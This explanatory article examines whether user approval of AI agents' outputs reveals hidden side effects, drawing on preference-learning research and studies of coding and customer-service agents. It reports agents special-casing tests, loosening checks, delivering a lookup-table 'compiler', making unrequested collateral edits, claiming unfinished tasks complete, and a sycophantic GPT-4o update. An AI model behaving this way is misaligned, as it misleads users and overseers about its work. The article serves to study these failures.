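# Whether user approval of an AI agent's results reveals hidden side effects

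## How approval became a training signal, and what agents change

User approval of an AI system's output is any sign from a person that the output was good, such as a thumbs-up, a star rating, or the choice of one answer over another. Companies that build assistants on language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text how to produce it) use these signs to compare versions of a model and to train the model to produce more of what people approve of. This training, known as preference learning, did much to turn language models into usable chat assistants. Many of the same models now work as agents, which edit files, run commands and change records, and a person who gives a thumbs-up at the end may have seen very little of that work. How useful that approval is depends on how the training uses it and what the method assumes about the person giving it.

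### From people's choices to a reward

After only its initial training, a language model continues text rather than answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied the right name, then continued with text about executive orders, online gambling law and plant breeders' rights. A model with further training gave the name and the dates in office, then stopped.

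*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did that further training for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers for the model to imitate. Then, for some 33,000 prompts, they ranked four to nine of the model's answers from best to worst. OpenAI split each ranking into pairwise comparisons, 36 for a ranking of nine, and used them to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. The last step needed no human ranking. The language model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. The contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, a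 model more than a hundred times its size.

The link between a choice and a number is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

where exp(a) is the constant e, about 2.72, raised to the power a. Say the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. Then exp(2.0) is 7.39, exp(0.5) is 1.65, and the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 7.39 / 9.04, or 82 per cent. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same prediction, because only the difference counts.

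Training applies the formula in reverse, starting from the choices people made and searching for the scores that make those choices most probable. Each comparison adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.20 if the rater picked A and 1.70 if the rater picked B, so a surprising choice changes the scores more.

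A thumbs-up comes without a second answer to compare it with. One solution is to train a model to predict whether users will approve of an answer. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this at Meta in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, using the heart that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a reply. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so they assembled a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, and trained a classifier to estimate the chance that a reply would get one. They used that estimate as a reward alongside others for helpfulness and safety. *KTO* (2024) also needs no pairs, but it trains the language model directly on answers labelled desirable or undesirable. Developers can also infer approval from behaviour, such as whether a user keeps an edit or complains about it.

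In a paired comparison, both answers respond to the same request, so whatever the request adds to both scores cancels out of the difference. A single thumbs-up has no such control, so it also reflects the kind of task, the user's mood and how the conversation was going beforehand. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in Meta's social chat characters. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed so much between, for instance, romantic role-play and image generation that a reward model could score well by recognising the type of conversation alone.

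Preference learning is now only one part of this later training. Lambert describes it as the stage that mostly governs style and hard-to-quantify tastes, alongside a newer stage that rewards answers a program can check, such as the solution to a maths problem. Developers differ in how much weight they give approval when training agents.

### What the method takes for granted about the rater

The Bradley–Terry formula follows from a specific model of how people err, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) describe in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. Each answer has a true value to the rater, but the rater perceives that value plus a random error and picks whichever answer seems better. If the errors for the two answers are independent and both come from the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the formula follows exactly. Such a rater sometimes picks the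 answer with the lower true value, more often when the two values are close, but never for a reason that recurs from one comparison to the next.

Random errors in people's judgements average out, and there is decent evidence that some real disagreement does too. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other on only about 73 per cent of comparisons, yet their rankings still produced a better assistant. In a direct test by Nie and colleagues, three people judged each pair of chat replies. One reward model was trained only on the pairs where all three agreed, and the other on one of the three labels, drawn at random for each pair. On a test set of unanimous pairs, both were right about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the untrained starting model. The noisier labels did no harm on this test, but the raters were judging which reply was more engaging, which is a matter of taste.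 Nie and colleagues warn that tasks demanding factual precision may need stricter agreement.

Averaging ratings does not remove an error that raters share. If everyone overrates a certain kind of answer by the same amount, the fitted score will settle on the true value plus that amount, and more ratings will only make the estimate of that wrong value more precise.

The method also requires raters to see what they are judging, a requirement that has mostly gone unstated. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that earlier theoretical work assumed raters had a full view. It proves that raters with a partial view can steer training towards behaviour that merely looks good.

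Chat comes fairly close to meeting that requirement, because the whole answer is on the screen, even if the reader cannot check every fact in it. But chat falls short on independent error. Nie and colleagues found that when the model asked a useful clarifying question, users tended to withhold the thumbs-up until the concrete answer arrived. A model trained to predict thumbs-ups therefore favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to react at the end of a conversation, when they were saying thank you and good night. When Han and colleagues trained models on heart reactions, the most heavily heart-trained model drew 28 per cent more hearts in a live test, but the share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent, and in some conversations it said goodbye at every turn.

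The best-known case is a 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that the model was behaving badly, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, attributed the failure to having "focused too much on short-term feedback". According to the company's fuller post of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

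OpenAI offers this as an early assessment. It changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, so the episode doesn't show that thumbs ratings alone would have had this effect. Before the release, the company had tried the new model on a small share of users, who seemed to like it, but some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users, and later called that the wrong decision. The users could read every word of the answers, and many approved because being agreed with is pleasant. Their errors were biased in the same direction, so collecting more ratings would not have corrected them.

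In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots using human comparisons of their behaviour. They showed raters two film clips at a time, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They then fitted a reward function to the choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, allowing for a 10 per cent chance that the rater had answered at random. One simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

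OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. Training made whatever movements won approval more likely, and on a flat image a hand in front of an object looks much like a hand around it, so the robot needed no plan to deceive. Allowing for random rater errors doesn't help here, because every rater watching through that camera would be liable to make the same mistake. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier for the raters to judge.

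### When the answer is no longer the product

An agent is a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files, running commands or changing records. Its trajectory is the full record of those actions and what each returned, from the request to the final message. Christiano and colleagues used "trajectory" in nearly the same sense, for a sequence of observations and actions, and their raters already judged a video of the trajectory instead of the record. The outcome is narrower still, covering only the result and the agent's summary of it, which the user sees at the end.

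Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent to fix a failing payment test. A test is a small program that runs part of the main code and checks the answer. This one places an order for three items at 4.99 each with 20 per cent off, and checks that the total is 11.98. The shop's code returns 11.97 because it rounds the discounted price of each item before adding them up. The agent reads a dozen files, runs the tests several times, edits something, and reports that it has fixed the problem and the payment test now passes. The developer sees the message and a green tick, and presses the thumbs-up.

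At least four different trajectories could have ended in that message and that tick.

| What the agent did | Are customers' totals right now? | What the outcome leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Added up the order first, then took off the discount and rounded | Yes | Nothing the developer would mind |
| Added a line that returns 11.98 for any order of three items at 4.99 with this discount | No | A special-cased test |
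| Changed the test to accept any total within 0.05 of 11.98 | No | A weakened check |
| Corrected the rounding, and also rewrote how the shop rounds refunds | Yes | A collateral change |

A special-cased test passes because the code recognises the test's inputs, even though the code doesn't solve the general problem. A weakened check is a test, validation or safeguard that someone has loosened, skipped or removed so that it no longer catches the fault it was meant to catch. A collateral change alters something the user did not ask the agent to touch. All three can be hidden side effects, which are changes or shortcuts that the outcome does not show and that the user would object to if they knew of them.

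A hidden side effect must meet both parts of that definition. If the agent's summary mentions that it loosened the test, the developer may be annoyed, but the change isn't hidden. If the developer would have welcomed the new refund rule, it doesn't count either, because there is no objection. A change can be hidden even if the developer could find it. The edited line is in a file the developer could open, but the agent didn't show it to them.

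In a chat, there is almost no gap between outcome and trajectory. Someone who asks for a letter to a customer gets the whole product in the answer, where a clumsy sentence or a wrong date is visible on the page. In the payment example, the product is the shop's code after the agent has finished, and the closing message is a small and selective part of what the agent made. This gap appeared before agents could do much. Lang and colleagues note that ChatGPT users could rate answers drawn from web pages that the model had read but they had not.

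If raters see only the outcomes of the honest fix and the special-cased test, with the same message and the same green tick, they have no basis for preferring either. The two scores are then equal, and the formula gives a predicted preference of 50 per cent. Adding more raters will only confirm this. Approval of a single outcome has the same limit, because a developer who looks no further is equally likely to give a thumbs-up to any of the four trajectories in the table.

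A thumbs-up could measure satisfaction, meaning that the user is pleased with what they were shown. It could also measure task success, which here means that the shop charges customers the right amount, or the absence of side effects, which means that the agent changed nothing the user would object to. It most directly measures satisfaction, but even that data is patchy because few people give a rating and those who do are not a random sample.

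The developer in the example is satisfied in all four cases, although the task succeeded in two of them and only one is free of side effects. Success and side effects need to be assessed separately because, in the case of the rewritten refund rule, the agent did exactly what the developer asked and also caused damage.

Users may also disapprove of careful work that has no side effects. Suppose the shop's written pricing policy requires rounding each item, so 11.97 was correct and the test is wrong. An agent might work this out, leave the files alone and tell the developer that the test contradicts the policy. The test would still fail, and a developer in a hurry might well press the thumbs-down.

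## What a finished-looking result can conceal

The developer in the payment example sees the same message and the same green tick however the agent made the test pass. But the four trajectories leave different evidence. The developer can find some of it by trying the shop, while some isn't in the shop's files at all.

### Where the evidence lies

A project's code usually lives in a repository, a folder of files together with the history of every change to them. From that history a developer can call up the changed lines, in which a plus sign marks an added line and a minus sign a removed one. For the special-cased test, they look like this:

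```diff
 def order_total(prices, discount):
+    if prices == [4.99, 4.99, 4.99] and discount == 0.20:
+        return 11.98
     return sum(round(p * (1 - discount), 2) for p in prices)
```

The last line still contains the faulty rounding. A developer who places the order from the failing test gets 11.98, which is correct. Three items at 2.49 with the same discount still come to 5.97 instead of 5.98, but the developer would notice this only by trying such an order and working out the right total by hand. Checking the test file wouldn't help, because the agent never changed it.

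The weakened check is a change to the test file only:

```diff
-    assert order_total([4.99, 4.99, 4.99], 0.20) == 11.98
+    assert abs(order_total([4.99, 4.99, 4.99], 0.20) - 11.98) <= 0.05
```

The shop works as it did before, so anyone who repeats the reported order sees 11.97 and knows that the fault remains. This version is therefore easier to catch by hand than the special-cased one. It is much harder to catch if the agent corrects the rounding as well as loosening the test. Every total is then right, and the damage appears only when a later edit introduces an error of up to 0.05 and the test still passes. Similarly, if the agent removes the line in the shop's code that rejects negative totals, the shop runs normally until an order produces one.

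For the collateral change, a list of the edited files is enough:

```text
totals.py     orders:  add up, take off the discount, then round
refunds.py    refunds: add up, take off the discount, then round
               (before: round each item)
```

A customer who paid 11.97 last week and returns the goods today now gets 11.98 back. Nobody testing orders would see this.

An agent that can run commands can also make changes that don't appear in any file. Suppose that, after editing the refund rule, it ran a script that recalculated last month's refunds in the shop's live database. The changed lines would look the same whether or not it had run the script. The evidence would be in the database and in the command log, the part of the trajectory that lists the agent's commands and their output.

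| Place of evidence | Special-cased test | Weakened check | Collateral change to refund code | Collateral change to refund records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final message | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Running program | Wrong totals on other orders, but the reported order looks right | The reported order is still wrong, unless the agent also fixed the rounding | A different refund, if the user issues one | A different amount, if the user looks up an old refund |
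| Changed lines in the shop's code | The two added lines | Nothing | The edited refund rule | Nothing |
| Test files | Nothing | The loosened comparison | Nothing | Nothing |
| Command log | The edit to the order code | The edit to the test | The edit to the refund code | The command that ran the script |
| Outside the repository | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | The altered records |

The first row is empty by definition, because these side effects are hidden. Trying the program exposes a fault only if the user happens to trigger it, and a user who has just read that the problem is fixed has little reason to issue a test refund.

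### Passing the test without doing the job

Agents have special-cased tests with far more than two lines of code. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programs to write, ranging from a small file reader to the core of an operating system. The agents could run one set of tests as they worked. The researchers withheld a second set, which used the same features in combination, as real users would.

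One task was to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. OpenAI's Codex agent compiled the visible test programs with a compiler already installed on the machine, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and delivered a "compiler" that looked up the answers. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The software directing the run selected the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

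Anyone who compiled their own program would discover this at once. Zhao and colleagues also found that such exploits were rare. Far more often, an agent built parts that worked separately but failed together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones, because the code that grouped results could not read columns created by the code that joined tables. The largest gaps between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size only roughly predicted the gap. Zhao and colleagues label the whole gap "reward hacking", meaning scoring well on a measure without meeting its purpose, but much of it looks more like unfinished work.

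A program can also work and still not be what the user asked for. *Building to the Test*, a Microsoft study by Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), had two agents rebuild an existing data table for web pages in a different programming framework. One agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and the other OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The researchers asked for a reusable library, meaning code that other developers can build into their own applications. They wrote 222 tests of the table's behaviour, such as sorting a column or changing its width. A library has no screen of its own, so the tests ran on a demo page that was supposed to use it.

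In six of the 18 runs, the agents had no access to these tests. They delivered real but incomplete libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 of the 222 tests. In the other 12 runs, the agents could run the tests and see which failed, but could not read the test code. One of these agents ignored the tests and scored 161. The remaining 11 runs scored 221 or 222, but in seven of them the demo page contained its own copy of some of the tested behaviour, while the library's version was unused or missing.

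Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling code in the libraries. When they switched off the resizing code in one GPT-5.5 library, all 29 resizing tests still passed, because the demo wasn't using that code. In a Claude run whose demo did use the library, the same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

In those seven runs, trying the program would not have revealed the fault, because the demo sorts and resizes correctly. The fault appears only when another developer tries to use the library elsewhere. Reading the final message would have misled the user further. One message described a finished table with sorting, selection and resizing, but the agent had put everything into a single file of 1,758 lines and created no library. The study had one task and three runs per agent in each condition, so it shows that this happens but not how common it is.

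### How much a passing test is worth

Weakened checks are harder to count, because editing a test may improve it. One indirect measure is how often agents edit or delete tests. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) compared 114,134 pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes submitted for review, from 391 Java projects. Within the same project and for changes of the same size, pull requests involving an agent had 24 to 30 per cent lower odds of modifying existing tests and 23 to 49 per cent lower odds of deleting tests. When agents helped to modify tests, the changes more often added assertions, the lines that specify the expected result.

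This is decent evidence that agents don't routinely remove tests to get their work accepted. It doesn't rule out changes like the loosened comparison in the payment example, which would count as an ordinary modified test. The sample also includes only changes that projects accepted, often after a person had worked on them too, so it leaves out anything reviewers caught and rejected.

A new test can be too weak to catch anything from the start. Nobody has loosened it, but the user sees the same green tick as with a weakened check. In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) set agents 90 test-writing tasks. They ran each agent's tests on working code, then replaced the code under test with an empty stand-in and ran the tests again. Useful tests pass on the working code and fail on the stand-in.

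In one task, GPT-5.4 tested a function that processed incoming mail for a document archive. It used messages that the function had already seen, so the function had nothing left to do. The test checked that the function returned zero, that it made no calls to mark messages as read, and that two messages were still in the mailbox. The test still passed after the researchers replaced the whole function with a line that returns zero. A better test would have used unread messages and checked that the function marked them as read.

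Raghavendra and colleagues repeatedly found that agents wrote tests with broad coverage but weak assertions. The agents also had to list the tests they had added, and most did so accurately. An agent's summary can therefore be accurate even when its tests would still pass if the feature were removed. The best agent met the full standard, which also required covering the cases experts considered essential, in 44 per cent of attempts.

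Other evidence shows that agent-written tests can be useful. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, planted 1,962 small bugs in code that agents had successfully repaired. Tests the agents had added caught 68 per cent of the bugs, compared with 46 per cent for the older tests in the same files. These agents had already solved their tasks, so their tests may be better than average.

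Some tests pass because they replace the difficult part with a mock, a stand-in for a real component. In the online shop, the mock might be a fake payment service that always accepts the card. Developers have good reasons to use mocks, but a test that relies on one can pass while the real service is failing. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that, among commits (saved sets of changes) that touched tests, 36 per cent of agents' commits added mocks, against 26 per cent of other commits. Within the same project, the figures were 36 and 28 per cent.

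In other cases the tests never run the new code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) covers 4,882 pull requests from five coding agents. In 65 per cent of the Python ones, the project's existing tests ran none of the changed lines, so a pass gave almost no evidence about the change. Overall, existing tests ran 62 per cent of the changed lines in the Java projects and 27 per cent in the Python projects. Where agents changed tests as well as code, their tests increased this coverage in only 36 per cent of the Java pull requests and 23 per cent of the Python ones.

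*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Tencent, provides the most direct measure of how far "all tests pass" can be trusted. It gave ten agents, including versions using Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 73 software features to build in stages. At each stage, an agent received a written specification, extended its own earlier code, and could write and run any tests. The researchers then ran hidden tests and did not tell the agent the result.

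Agents ended 74 per cent of stages with their own tests passing. In those stages, the code passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent across all stages. Learning that the agent's tests had passed would therefore barely have changed a user's estimate of the chance that the code would pass the hidden tests. When the agent's last test run had failed, the code still passed the hidden tests 45 per cent of the time. The difference was even smaller between agents on the same stage of the same task, at 53 per cent when the agent's own tests had passed and 48 per cent when they had failed.

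In all 60 stages that Wang and colleagues checked, the agent could have known what the hidden tests required, so the failures can't be dismissed as the result of unfair tests. The agent's own tests had covered every listed requirement and passed in these stages, but the hidden tests had failed. The specifications stated the expected behaviour outright in 34 stages. In the other 26, it followed from the specifications or from the code that the agent started with.

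Agents also ended 367 stages with a test still failing, and in 321 of these they said the failure was unrelated to their work or predated it. They could easily have checked by running the same test on the code as it was at the start of the stage, but they did so in only 23 of the 321 cases. Some of the unchecked explanations were probably right, given how often code with a failing test passed the hidden tests. But a user who reads that the one remaining failure is unrelated would assume the agent had checked.

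### Missed requirements and unrequested edits

The payment test checks a single number. Real requests often come with conditions, such as not breaking older code that depends on the same function, and the tests for the main request may not cover them. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Gate*, took such conditions from reviewers' comments on real pull requests and built 303 repair tasks around them in 75 Python projects. Each task has functional tests for whether the agent fixed the reported fault and constraint tests for whether it met the extra condition.

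In one task, a program silently accepted a type of data it could not handle. The agent had to make it raise an error whose message named the unsupported type. A repair that raised a vague error would pass the functional test but fail the constraint test.

He and colleagues gave four models the tasks with the condition written out. Of the 644 repairs that passed the functional tests, 221 (34.3 per cent) broke the condition. The researchers then repeated the experiment without telling the models about the condition.

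| Model | Repairs that passed the functional tests | Of these, broke the stated condition | Share that broke it | Share when not told of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 227 | 67 | 29.5% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 187 | 67 | 35.8% | 49.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 202 | 72 | 35.6% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 79.2% |
| All four | 644 | 221 | 34.3% | 49.0% |

Stating the condition helped, but even the strongest model still broke it in more than a quarter of its apparently successful repairs. The rate is probably lower for everyday requests, because He and colleagues planted the faults themselves and kept only tasks in which a natural-looking repair could break the condition. They call these failures hidden because the functional tests miss them, but an agent might still have admitted the omission in its final message.

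A similar gap appears when agents are asked to tidy code. In 70 tasks, Raghavendra and colleagues asked agents to reorganise existing code without changing what it does. Every model passed the tests 60 to 80 per cent of the time, but success rates were 15 to 40 percentage points lower on a checklist written by experts and marked by a language model. One task required agents to replace an old two-step procedure and delete it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the replacement but left the old procedure in place. A hidden test also caught a fault in the new code, but leftover code doesn't by itself make a test fail or change what a user sees on the screen.

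Collateral changes are the opposite problem, where the agent does more than the user asked. Goel and colleagues measured this in 7,660 successful runs by 18 models. They divided each agent's changes into blocks, undid one block at a time, and reran the task's tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed without it. They did the same with human developers' fixes for the same problems.

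On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from Python projects, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer. Outside the test files, the ratio was only 1.09. Tests made up 61 per cent of the extra edits, program code 21 per cent and documentation 13 per cent. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five languages, program code made up 58 per cent of the extra edits.

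In program code alone, an average of 11 per cent of the blocks in an agent's solution were unneeded on SWE-bench Verified and 20 per cent on DeepSWE, compared with 14 and 22 per cent for human developers. By this measure, agents are no more prone to unneeded changes than people are. But when Goel and colleagues used a stronger check on SWE-bench Verified, which also compared how the program behaved outside the task's tests, agents went from 2.3 percentage points better than developers to 4.5 points worse.

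An unneeded block may sit inside the very function the user wanted fixed, so not every unneeded block is a collateral change. The ones most like the rewritten refund rule are in parts of the program that the human developer didn't change. Of 14,591 blocks of agent-written code, 2,607 lay outside every function the developer had changed. About 1,600 of those, or roughly one in nine of all the blocks, were also unneeded. Agents could have had good reasons for some of them, and no human reviewers judged which ones they would have removed.

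These benchmarks would not detect the recalculated refunds, because they grade the files an agent leaves in an isolated test environment, where there are no customers and no live database to alter.

### Shortcuts, mistakes and harmless extras

A user would object to the lookup-table compiler whatever the reason for it. It also looks deliberate, because it is hard to store the answers to the tests by accident. It is less clear whether the missing libraries at Microsoft were deliberate. One agent's working notes included a plan to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe" (the harness is the software that runs the tests), which suggests that it was trying to pass the tests rather than fulfill the request. But the final messages described complete libraries, which could mean the agent had lost track of what it had built. Ma and colleagues consider both explanations. Either way, the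 user would object, because the library they asked for isn't there.

Most of the failures at Tencent look like honest mistakes. In 239 stages, the agent failed the hidden tests even though it had no earlier failure to deal with and its own tests covered every listed requirement and passed. Wrong logic or a misread specification explained 54 per cent of these failures, and a missed case or partial implementation another 24 per cent. When an agent failed a stage, it went through the next one without noticing the error 95 per cent of the time, so its final message could hardly have mentioned it. Users would object to the bugs, but a bug in the feature they asked for is a failed task, not a side effect. A user who gives a thumbs-up before the bug appears will still have approved work that contains it.

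Extra tests and documentation are mostly harmless, and many users would welcome them, although someone has to read and maintain them. Unneeded program code deserves more suspicion. Goel and colleagues probed the unneeded blocks on SWE-bench Verified and found that 89 per cent changed what the program did, for instance by suppressing an error or raising one on inputs similar to those in the request. The other 11 per cent were duplicate checks and guards with no effect. Project maintainers also have their own standards. In a separate study that Goel and colleagues cite, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

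Agents are not very good at sorting needed edits from unneeded ones for the user. Goel and colleagues asked models to justify each of their finished changes and drop any they could not. The models found only 36 per cent of the unneeded blocks of code, and about a third of the blocks they dropped were needed.

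## Whether satisfaction ratings track what the agent did

A user who never opens a changed file might still sense that a job has gone badly. If so, ratings would be lower after bad work than after good work, and a company with enough ratings could learn something about the quality of the work without inspecting it. Testing this requires ratings and a separate record of what the agent did. Customer service is a convenient place to get both, because a database records the result when an agent cancels an order or changes a flight.

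### Satisfied raters and failed tasks

One shortcut companies use to choose between versions of an agent is to have one language model play the customer and another score the conversation, then release the version with the higher score. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) of Amazon examined whether these scores reflect completed tasks. They collected about 3,700 transcripts by running 25 agent configurations, built on models from six companies, on the retail and airline tasks of τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service problems. After each conversation, a program compared the database with the state it should have been in. For retail tasks, a language model also checked a written condition, but this changed the result in only 4.5 per cent of the cases where it applied.

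Three people separately rated 150 transcripts for satisfaction on a scale of 1 to 7. They saw only the messages a customer would see and did not know which agent had written them or whether the task had succeeded. A combined rating of 5 or more counts as satisfied.

| Panel's rating | Task failed | Task succeeded | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 23 | 17 | 57.5% |
| Not satisfied | 63 | 47 | 57.3% |
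| All transcripts | 86 | 64 | 57.3% |

Of the 40 conversations that satisfied the panel, 57.5 per cent were failures, about the same as the 57.3 per cent failure rate for the whole sample. A random choice of 40 conversations would have included about as many failures. By contrast, if 90 per cent of all the tasks had failed, the same 57.5 per cent would have shown that satisfaction picked out the better conversations. The panel was satisfied with 26.7 per cent of the failures and 26.6 per cent of the successes, so knowing that it was satisfied barely changes the odds that the task succeeded.

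Bodhwani and colleagues also compare the 57.5 per cent with a ceiling of 20 per cent, which they think a sound measure should not exceed. This comparison is less useful because any uninformative rating would exceed the ceiling in a sample with so many failures.

With only forty conversations in the group, chance alone could move its failure rate by about 15 percentage points either way. The satisfaction scores from all 150 transcripts are better evidence. Their correlation with success was −0.147, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. A correlation that close to zero could be due to chance, but it makes a useful positive relationship unlikely.

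The raters' agreement score was 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, so they weren't rating carelessly. They also rated tone, clarity, helpfulness and whether they would come back, and none of these ratings tracked success either. Of the conversations they rated highly for helpfulness, 63 per cent had failed.

### Why a failed conversation can feel fine

In one retail task, a customer asks how many t-shirt options the shop has and wants all pending t-shirt orders changed to purple, size small, v-neck and polyester. The agent identifies the customer by name and postcode, lists the options, and reports that both modifications are complete. The customer ends the chat satisfied. Twelve of the agent's 13 actions were correct, but one pending order never changed. The panel rated the conversation 5.5 out of 7. The messages would have read the same if the order had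 changed, so the panel had no reason to rate it lower.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, sorted 1,730 failed τ²-bench runs by their closing message. The agent claimed to have completed something it had not in 45 per cent of the airline failures and 47 per cent of the retail failures. It did so in only 3 per cent of the telecom failures, where the customer shares control and can check the state of things. The telecom tasks differ in other ways too, so the customer's ability to check may not explain the whole gap.

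Bodhwani and colleagues also ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 12 versions with identical instructions and tools, changing only settings such as the maximum reply length or number of steps per conversation. Eight versions worked normally, and four were deliberately given limits too tight for most tasks. The panel rated some of these conversations, as did two language-model raters, one that saw only the messages and one that also saw the agent's actions.

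| Versions | Tasks completed | Panel (1–7) | Model that saw only messages (1–7) | Model that also saw actions (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight working versions | 65% | 4.2 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Three with replies cut short | 7% | 2.9 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| One stopped after six steps | 0% | 4.6 | 4.9 | 2.7 |

Bodhwani and colleagues describe satisfaction as staying nearly flat while success collapsed. That fits the ratings from the model that saw only messages, whose average fell from 4.7 to 4.1 across the four broken versions. It fits the panel's ratings less well, since the panel gave three of those four versions its lowest averages. Anyone can see that a reply breaks off in the middle. The version that stopped after six steps, however, wrote helpful messages but never got as far as changing the order. It completed no tasks, yet the panel gave it the second-highest average of the 12 versions. The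 exact averages are unreliable because each version had only about a dozen rated conversations, but it makes sense that people marked the agent down for damage they could see.

### Raters who could see the actions

Bodhwani and colleagues used the same two kinds of model rater on the 25 agents. The last column below gives the chance that a rater scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would give 50 per cent.

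| Rater | Approved conversations that failed | All conversations that failed | Success scored above failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human panel, messages only | 57.5% | 57.3% | 44% |
| Model, messages only | 32.7% | 40.2% | 49% |
| Model, messages, actions and task | 20.0% | 40.2% | 73% |

The rater with access to the actions did much better, but its instructions were also different. The messages-only model was told to play an ordinary shopper and rate how the chat felt. The other was told to play an operations supervisor, was told what the customer was supposed to get, and was instructed to put company policy and task completion first. Some of the improvement may therefore come from these differences rather than from access to the actions. Its advantage was also smaller on the panel's 150 transcripts, where 47.6 per cent of the conversations it approved had failed. It gave the t-shirt conversation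 7 out of 7, although it could have found the missing change in the record.

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings from the same rater, on the same question, before and after the rater saw more evidence. It tested nine agents, including ones using GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on copies of real websites where the agents had to book, order or send something. A language model played each user. It rated the work after seeing the agent's final reply and open browser tabs, then again after seeing what had changed on the site. Of 800 failed tasks, the simulated users judged 56 per cent complete at first and 27 per cent complete after seeing the changes. The chance that they scored a successful task above a failed one rose from 62 to 76 per cent.

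Some of those failures were stops the user had asked for. A cautious user might ask for a draft to review, for example, and the scoring program would mark the agent down for not sending it. Li and colleagues examined 343 failures and found that 138 were of this kind. Among the other 205, the extra evidence still helped, reducing the share that the simulated users judged done from 46 to 27 per cent. The simulated users initially judged 55 per cent of these failures done when the agent's final reply misreported the outcome, compared with 41 per cent when the reply was accurate.

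### How far the panel's result reaches

The panel's instructions made this result more likely. Bodhwani and colleagues told the raters to judge "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics", and reminded them that an agent can feel great without solving the problem. The raters were also reading other people's conversations, and a real customer who wants an order changed has more reason to care whether the agent changed it.

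For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 adults to play the customers in 165 tasks from τ-bench, the forerunner of τ²-bench, and asked them whether the agent had completed the task. The participants judged 70.6 per cent of the failed runs successful, and 33 per cent of the successful runs unsuccessful or only partly successful. So they accepted failures about as often as successes, even though the screen showed traces of the agent's actions.

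These people were still being paid to play a part. Later audits found faults in τ-bench's tasks and scoring, so some runs marked as failures may have been fine. Some participants may also have been unhappy with a correct result, such as the agent refusing a refund that the airline's rules forbid. When participants said that policy had prevented the task, the benchmark had counted the run as a success 81 per cent of the time. Such refusals may partly explain why the panel's correlation was slightly negative, and showing customers more of the agent's work wouldn't make them like a refusal.

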